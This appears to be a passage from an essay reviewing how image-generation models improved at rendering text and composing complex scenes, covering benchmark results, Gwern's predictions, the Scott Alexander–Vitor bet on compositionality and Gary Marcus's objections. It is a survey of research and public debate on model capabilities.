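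| Model | Date | General design | Text it could render |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | Diffusion, from a CLIP vector | "STOP", on a stop sign |
| DALL-E 3 | Autumn 2023 | Diffusion, with a T5 text encoder | Some words, unreliably; no published rate |
| GPT-4o image generation (GPT Image 1) | March 2025 | Autoregressive | LongText-Bench 95.6 / 61.9; UltraText Bench 37.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | November 2025 | Built on Gemini 3 Pro; otherwise undisclosed | No rate from Google |
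| ChatGPT Images 2.0 (GPT Image 2) | April 2026 | Undisclosed | LongText-Bench 96.0 / 96.1; UltraText Bench 99.4 |
| Nano Banana 2 | By May 2026 | Undisclosed | LongText-Bench 98.1 / 94.9; UltraText Bench 97.0 |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | September 2026 | Undisclosed | No rate from OpenAI |

The LongText-Bench figures come from *Boogu-Image-0.1*. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) lists Nano Banana 2's Chinese score as 96.5%, but in *Boogu-Image-0.1* that is the model's average across the two languages, so the number may have been copied from the wrong column.

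LongText-Bench no longer separates good models from excellent ones. HiDream-O1-Image, an 8-billion-parameter model, scored about 98% on it in both languages but only 45.6 on the newer UltraText Bench. GPT Image 1 and GPT Image 2 have nearly the same English score on LongText-Bench but very different scores on UltraText Bench.

The tests also disagree about particular models. On CVTG-2K, *HiDream-O1-Image* reports word accuracy of 90.0% for GPT Image 2, 85.7% for GPT Image 1 and 78.8% for Nano Banana 2. UltraText Bench puts Nano Banana 2 far ahead of GPT Image 1, even on its easiest English prompts (98.8 against 75.8). Some of the discrepancy may come from the tools used to read the images. Recognition software can misread correct lettering, while an AI judge can silently correct a misspelling. *OneIG-Bench* (2025) gave GPT-4o poor scores, with an average edit distance of 18 on short texts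 and 85 on long ones, but its makers thought the pictures looked accurate and mostly blamed their strict scoring rule.

### Gwern's 2026 note and the errors that remain

In a second note added to *Scaling Image Generation Will Work* in mid-2026, Gwern wrote that several image generators, especially Nano Banana Pro and ChatGPT Images 2.0, "can do large amounts of high-accuracy text", and that the severe problems are "now largely forgotten".

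This is a fair description of the best products. At its low quality setting, GPT Image 2 scored 99.4 on the hardest English prompts in *UltraText Bench* and 98.6 on the hardest Chinese ones. Nano Banana 2 scored about 97 on both. OpenAI's marketing is also consistent with this, since the GPT-4o launch post had a section on text rendering and the post for Images 2.5 has none.

But some of the severe problems were very recent when Gwern wrote. GPT Image 1.5, OpenAI's previous model, scored 97.3 on the easiest English prompts but 39.2 on the easiest Chinese ones and 18.2 on the hardest. Many of the models people can download and run themselves are still at that level or worse. The best downloadable model in the test, Boogu-Image-0.1-Base, had a composite score of 77.9, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 7.5.

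Long passages are still the most common problem for models below the very top. From the easiest to the hardest English prompts, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro falls from 97.7 to 75.4, Boogu-Image-0.1-Base from 84.2 to 57.7, and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2512 from 86.5 to 42.9. The harder prompts have more separate regions as well as more text, so these scores don't show which of the two causes the drop. Results on CVTG-2K hint that adding regions hurts some models. Between two regions and five, GPT Image 1 falls from 87.8% to 82.2%, while GPT Image 2 goes from 89.0% to 90.4%, an exception to the survey's statement that all systems get worse as regions are added.

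About 16% of the scored pictures from GPT Image 2, the leading model on UltraText Bench, fell short of a perfect rating on at least one of the six measures. That isn't a misspelling rate, because some of those pictures may have lost points for layout, and a perfect rating doesn't guarantee perfect text. The researchers show a picture of computer code that got full marks despite degraded small characters, but they didn't measure how often this happens. Ten people also helped evaluate the judge's scores, but the paper doesn't report how far they agreed with it.

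The same is true of most scripts other than Latin and Chinese. According to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT’s new Images 2.0 model is surprisingly good at generating text*, OpenAI says Images 2.0 understands Japanese, Korean, Hindi and Bengali text better than before, but these benchmarks don't cover those languages. Dense diagrams are only slightly better documented. UltraText Bench includes infographics and dashboards, but 18 prompts for each are too few for a precise failure rate.

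### Many changes at once

Gwern predicted in 2022 that the problem of garbled text could be solved, and it was. It is much harder to tell why from the released models, because their makers changed many things at once or disclosed little about them. Betker and colleagues wrote that DALL-E 3 had many improvements over DALL-E 2 that they couldn't test separately, for lack of time and computing power. For GPT-4o, OpenAI changed the type of generator, joined it to a large language model, trained it jointly on images and text, and applied what the company called "aggressive post-training". The system card for Images 2.0 doesn't describe the model's architecture, size or training data, and OpenAI declined to tell TechCrunch what kind of model it is.

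The apparent return of autoregressive generators doesn't fully explain the improvement in spelling, because an autoregressive design doesn't guarantee good spelling and short texts don't require one. Gwern's 2026 note calls both Nano Banana Pro and Images 2.0 "seemingly autoregressive", and the first DALL-E, which could draw readable words, was autoregressive too. But Parti was also autoregressive and still made spelling mistakes, and Qwen-Image, a diffusion model, scored about 94% on LongText-Bench in both languages.

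GPT-4o may still use diffusion. OpenAI's launch post includes a demonstration picture of a whiteboard, with a diagram running from tokens through a transformer and then diffusion to pixels, and a suggestion to combine an autoregressive prior with "a powerful decoder". The picture isn't a technical disclosure, but if the whiteboard describes the real system, GPT-4o has a prior and a decoder, as DALL-E 2 did.

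Autoregressive generators also tend to include a large language model, as Gwern had recommended. NVIDIA built one, described in *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), by taking a language model with 30 billion parameters and training it further to predict image tokens. If a language model that size has already learned how its tokens are spelled, that knowledge could carry over to the text in its images. This seems to matter more than the order in which the pixels are generated, but nobody has tested it on the leading products.

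Extra computation during generation is another confound. The NVIDIA system plans each picture, generates up to four versions and uses another model to choose the best. With the image generator unchanged, these steps raised the system's score on GenEval2, a test of how well pictures match their prompts, from 31.7 to 52.6. Images 2.0 can also check its own output, so some of its accuracy may come from catching misspellings after it makes them.

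Where companies have released the same kind of model in two sizes, the bigger one spells slightly better. Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 Klein scored 19.6 on UltraText Bench with 4 billion parameters and 22.9 with 9 billion. HiDream's version with over 200 billion parameters beat its 8-billion-parameter version on LongText-Bench by less than half a percentage point, but the smaller version's score was already near the maximum. Other choices can matter more than size. Three developers offer accelerated versions of their models, which scored between 8 and 15 points lower on fidelity than the standard versions, although differences in settings may account for part of the gap.

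## Bets and human-judged tests of complex scenes

Deciding whether a picture matches a complicated description takes more judgement than counting correctly spelled words, so much of the evidence on compositionality comes from people looking at pictures. The best-known example began as a $100 bet.

### The bet between Scott Alexander and Vitor

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried designing stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2 in 2022 and found that it kept muddling the parts of a scene. He guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of the problem, perhaps within months. Gwern had written something similar.

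A commenter called Vitor disagreed, arguing that DALL-E 2 failed because it lacked the internal model of the world needed to understand such a prompt. Vitor thought language models had the same fault and did well only on vague requests such as poetry. Truly solving the problem seemed to Vitor "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence.

Alexander explained his side in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had published lists of prompts that the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed. Alexander tried them on a newer version of GPT-3, which correctly answered five to seven of the nine that GPT-2 had failed and about four and a half of the six that the original GPT-3 had failed. He extrapolated that OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 "in a year or two", much bigger but otherwise basically the same, and that it would solve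 the image problems too.

The two agreed to give five prompts to the best image model available on 1 June 2025, with Alexander choosing the model. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* has the full terms. In paraphrase, the prompts were:

1. Stained glass: a woman in a library has a raven on her shoulder, and the raven has a key in its mouth.
2. Oil painting: a man in a factory looks at a cat that is wearing a top hat.
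3. Digital art: a child crosses a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail.
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holds a fox that is wearing lipstick.
5. Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holds a red basketball.

The model would generate ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. Some models would not generate humans, so the pictures could show robots instead.

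The bet strictly required every detail to be correct, but allowing ten attempts per prompt made it easier to win. A model that gets any given picture right only 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success on a prompt (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and about a 77% chance of winning the bet by passing three or more of the five prompts.

If the two disagreed about the result, Gwern would decide. Gwern had already argued in public that known techniques would fix these problems, and so was hardly neutral. This mattered little in the end, because people at another company did the contested scoring and even Marcus later agreed that Alexander had won.

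### The scores

| Model | Pictures from | Scorer | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | June 2022 | Alexander | 0 |
| Imagen | September 2022 | Alexander | 3 (cat, llama, farmer) |
| Imagen | September 2022 | Surge AI's raters | 1 (cat) |
| DALL-E 3 | January 2024 | Surge AI's raters | 2 (cat, farmer) |
| Imagen 3 | December 2024 | Alexander | 3 (cat, llama, farmer) |
| Imagen 3 | December 2024 | A LessWrong user | 4 (all but the raven) |
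| GPT-4o | June 2025 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing | 5 |

Alexander declared victory early, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. By his count, Imagen had passed three prompts, Parti had passed two, and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion had passed none. Parti drew a third prompt correctly on its eleventh attempt, but only ten were allowed. Many readers thought he had judged Imagen too leniently, so Surge AI, a company that pays people to label data and evaluate models, asked its own raters. They clearly accepted only the cat prompt, and Alexander agreed to wait.

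Scorers disagreed about the same pictures for the llama prompt, which Alexander had counted as a pass. Surge AI first showed people the picture without the prompt and asked them to guess the prompt. Nobody described a bell on the tail. One person saw it around the llama's neck, and another saw it hanging from the snout. Then ten raters compared each picture with the real prompt, and five of them accepted the best one. The others doubted that the globe on the llama's rump was a bell, weren't sure whether the llama or the rider was carrying it, or thought the robot looked more like a teenager than a child. Knowing what to look for probably makes people more likely to see the globe as a bell near the tail.

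Even if the raters had accepted the llama, Imagen would still have been one prompt short. They rejected the farmer pictures outright because the robot didn't look like a farmer, the background didn't look like a cathedral, and most of the balls were orange.

Surge AI repeated the exercise with newer models in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024). Five raters accepted nine of DALL-E 3's ten cat pictures and two of its ten farmers, but none of its other thirty pictures. None of its llamas had a bell near the tail. Two of the astronaut pictures came close. In one, the fox wore lipstick but seemed to float beside the astronaut, and in the other, the astronaut held the fox but the lipstick looked like a cherry or a tongue. The raters rejected all 50 of Midjourney's pictures.

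Imagen 3 may have been good enough to win in December 2024. A LessWrong user gave it four points after generating only four pictures per prompt. Alexander gave it three because he saw no lipstick on the fox. Nobody from Surge AI scored it, so Alexander let the bet run to its deadline.

GPT-4o then drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. Gwern wrote, "I think I agree he has clearly won the bet", and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. That was a little lenient, but four scenes would have passed even if he had rejected the ball. Five correct scenes on first attempts are much stronger evidence than the bet required.

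### How early the optimists were

In May 2022, Gwern wrote that Imagen was "already" strong support for his explanation, which was premature for complex scenes. Four months later, Surge AI's raters clearly accepted Imagen's pictures for only one of Alexander's five prompts. Surge AI also had 20 people compare Imagen with DALL-E 2. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two, and one of Imagen's wins was the cat prompt, where some raters weren't sure who was supposed to wear the hat. Imagen did better in Google's own tests, which used far more prompts, so it probably was an improvement. But the improvement was modest on scenes like these, and Gwern had been judging mostly from samples that Google chose to publish.

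Alexander's forecast for DALL-E 3 was also too optimistic. The model arrived on schedule but passed only two prompts, and it differed from DALL-E 2 in more than size.

Forecasters made a similar mistake. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win that year to the satisfaction of Edwin Chen, who ran Surge AI's evaluations. The community forecast from 85 people was 90%, but the question resolved No. Alexander mentions a prediction-market estimate of 62%, which looks more sensible in hindsight. One miss at 90% is weak evidence against the forecasters, especially since DALL-E 3 fell one prompt short and had two near misses. They also had to guess how strict Chen would be.

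This suggests that the problem took about three years to fix in released products, rather than the few weeks between Gwern's comment and Imagen. It doesn't refute Gwern's original prediction, which had no date.

### Conwell and Ullman's tests of relations

Alexander used only five prompts, which he chose because DALL-E 2 did badly on prompts of that kind. The psychologists Colin Conwell and Tomer Ullman ran a more systematic test in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (2022). They took 15 basic relations, eight of them physical, such as "in" and "under", and seven between agents, such as "chasing" and "helping". They wrote five prompts for each relation and collected 1,350 pictures from DALL-E 2, and 169 people judged which pictures matched their prompts. Agreement between pictures and prompts averaged about 22% overall and 16.9% for the physical relations.

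Gwern attacked the study in a LessWrong thread about DALL-E 2's inability to count. Gwern argued that Conwell and Ullman had only measured the faults of unCLIP, which OpenAI had adopted knowing that it made pictures more varied and attractive but less accurate, and that they had drawn conclusions about "other current image generation models" without testing any, even GLIDE. Gwern added that the Imagen and Parti papers had already shown that those models did not have these problems.

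Gwern made the same complaint about the post that started the thread, whose author had suggested that DALL-E 2's counting errors might hint at how human visual thinking works. The author replied that the aim had been to find the limits of one system and use it as a case study, not to argue against current AI methods, and objected that Gwern had attributed phrases to the post that weren't in it. Gwern answered that a system deliberately made worse at certain tasks is useless as a case study of those tasks.

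The complaint about generalizing from one system is fair, but the claim that Imagen and Parti were free of such faults is wrong. Parti's developers had published examples of its muddled scenes, and Surge AI soon found that Imagen failed too.

A later study from the same group, *Relations, Negations, and Numbers* (Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman, 2024), tests Gwern's objection more directly because its model, DALL-E 3, doesn't use unCLIP. The researchers paired everyday objects at random under seven physical relations to make prompts such as "a potato under a spoon", and showed people 18 pictures for each of 35 prompts. GPT-4 normally rewrites prompts before DALL-E 3 draws them, so the researchers added an instruction to leave the wording unchanged. Agreement was 45%, compared with 16.9% for DALL-E 2 on similar prompts.

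So DALL-E 2 was a poor guide to other models, as Gwern had said, but replacing unCLIP didn't come close to solving the problem. Conwell and colleagues also tested a system in which GPT-4 plans where each object should go and a version of Stable Diffusion then fills in the layout. This system, which doesn't use unCLIP either, scored only 29.4%. It did especially badly at "covering", partly because its flat layout of boxes couldn't properly show that one object hides another.

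DALL-E 3 had trouble with other simple requests too. When the prompt asked for something that is *not* a particular object, only 12.3% of judgements were favourable, rising to 40.7% when GPT-4 could rewrite the prompt. For counting, agreement fell from about 75% for one object to about 9% for six. The failures with one object, such as a single potato, suggest that some of the failures in these tests have little to do with combining objects.

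Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported more favorable results for DALL-E 3 in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*. They reran the 75 prompts from 2022, slightly rewording 25 to get past OpenAI's content rules. DALL-E 3 beat DALL-E 2 on every relation, and average agreement was above 80% for "on", "in" and "near". But it did significantly worse when the researchers swapped the two objects so that, for example, a rabbit chased a tiger. It also did badly on most prompts that combined two relations, such as a spoon tied to a box that is near a cylinder.

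Both groups suspected that DALL-E 3's success depended on how often it had seen an arrangement in training. Conwell and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.43) between raters' agreement and how often parts of a prompt appear in books. Fu and colleagues used a language model to estimate how plausible each prompt was, and found a much weaker correlation (0.09). Familiarity seems to help, but there is little evidence that it explains most of the failures.

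### Marcus's objection

Marcus replied to Alexander's victory post almost at once with *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won the bet and that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2, but denied that passing a few prompts shows that a model has mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have ended up in the training data, and a developer could have created extra examples to fix those particular failures.

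Contamination is possible but seems unlikely to be the main explanation. DALL-E 3 and Midjourney failed most of the prompts even though the prompts had been public for more than a year. Marcus himself found that GPT-4o could handle a new, similar prompt, drawing a nightclub scene in which a scientist holds a blue frisbee with a red basketball on it.

Marcus's stronger evidence is a prompt that GPT-4o failed four times in a row. He asked for five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. In the first picture the man had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. GPT-4o did fail to follow the prompt, but its errors differ from DALL-E 2's, since Marcus doesn't report that it gave the bear's heads to the dog. It had trouble drawing familiar things with an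 unusual number of parts, which is perhaps closer to the rabbit chasing the tiger than to the red and blue cubes.

Alexander had also published a prompt that GPT-4o couldn't get quite right. It combined a fox in lipstick, a red basketball under the fox's arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on the fox's shoulder with a key in its mouth. He compared the model to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and thought that a system that could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue would do better. Marcus blamed inherent limitations of language models and predicted that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

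### Benchmarks since the bet

On ordinary prompts, later tests mostly favour Alexander. GenEval, a 2023 benchmark, checks details such as the colours, counts and positions of a few objects. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that top scores have risen from 0.61 to about 0.90. The true figure may be higher. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) warns that a fixed automatic judge can fail to keep up as image models change. In *EPIC* (2026), a paper on improving compositional images, GPT-5.5 regraded 227 pictures that GenEval's grader had failed and passed 190 of them. The audit covered only failed pictures, so it could not find any that were wrongly passed.

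GPT-4o, the model that won the bet, scored between 91 and 94 out of 100 for attributes, relations and compound descriptions on the long English prompts in *UniGenBench++* (2025), and its successor scored 96 or 97. Models of the same generation as GPT-4o scored lower on other tests. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) lists scores of about 73 for both GPT Image 1 (the GPT-4o generator) and Google's Nano Banana on scenes with several relations. Professional raters in *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) gave GPT Image 1 a score of 5.48 out of 10 for matching the prompt, compared with 8.96 for GPT Image 2.

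Results on less familiar tasks support Marcus. Gu, Li and colleagues wrote 1,200 pairs of prompts for *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (2026). Each pair describes the same layout, once from the viewer's position and once from the position of an object in the scene. For example, if a man faces the viewer with chopsticks in his left hand, they should appear on the right of the picture. A picture passes only if everything is in the right place and facing the right way.

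| Model | Viewer's position | Object's position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | 33.3% | 17.0% |
| GPT Image 2 | 68.2% | 38.2% |
| Seedream 5.0 | 64.1% | 44.3% |

GPT Image 1 passed only 43.1% of the time even on the simplest layouts, where one object is beside another from the viewer's position. Some of those failures must come from objects facing the wrong way, which Alexander's prompts didn't test.

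Errors also seem to compound. The hardest prompts in this benchmark require two changes of viewpoint, one after the other. If the two steps failed independently, the commercial models' accuracy should have been about 15.0%, but Gu and colleagues measured 10.5%. This agrees with *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a survey in which Vatsa, Bharati and Singh argue that models that can handle negation, counting or spatial relations one at a time break down when a prompt combines them. They call this a fundamental flaw in the models' architecture. That claim is harder to reconcile with GPT Image 2 doing more than twice as well as GPT Image 1, although OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it changed the architecture in between.

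*GenOlympiad* is the hardest of these tests. Its 801 prompts include a compass on a boat whose needle must point at the setting sun, and 23 dice that must add up to 131. Nano Banana Pro did best among the image models, meeting every requirement on 23.9% of the prompts that the automatic grader could score, compared with 14.9% for GPT Image 2.5 and 5.2% for GPT Image 1. Hu and colleagues chose prompts that current models find difficult, so these figures don't show how often the models fail in normal use. Many of the prompts also test arithmetic or physics more than composition. Still, the results support Marcus's prediction so far, because people who look for failures can still find them easily.

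The test results fit less well with Gwern's explanation. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT Image 2.5's score rose from 14.9% to 33.0% with no change to the image model. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote code to draw the pictures instead of using an image generator, scored 40.5%, though its pictures were less attractive. On these prompts, language models seem to be ahead of image generators. That gap is roughly where Gwern located the problem in 2022. Spatial reasoning was an exception, as rewriting the prompts lowered GPT Image 2.5's score on those tasks from 18.4% to 12.5%.
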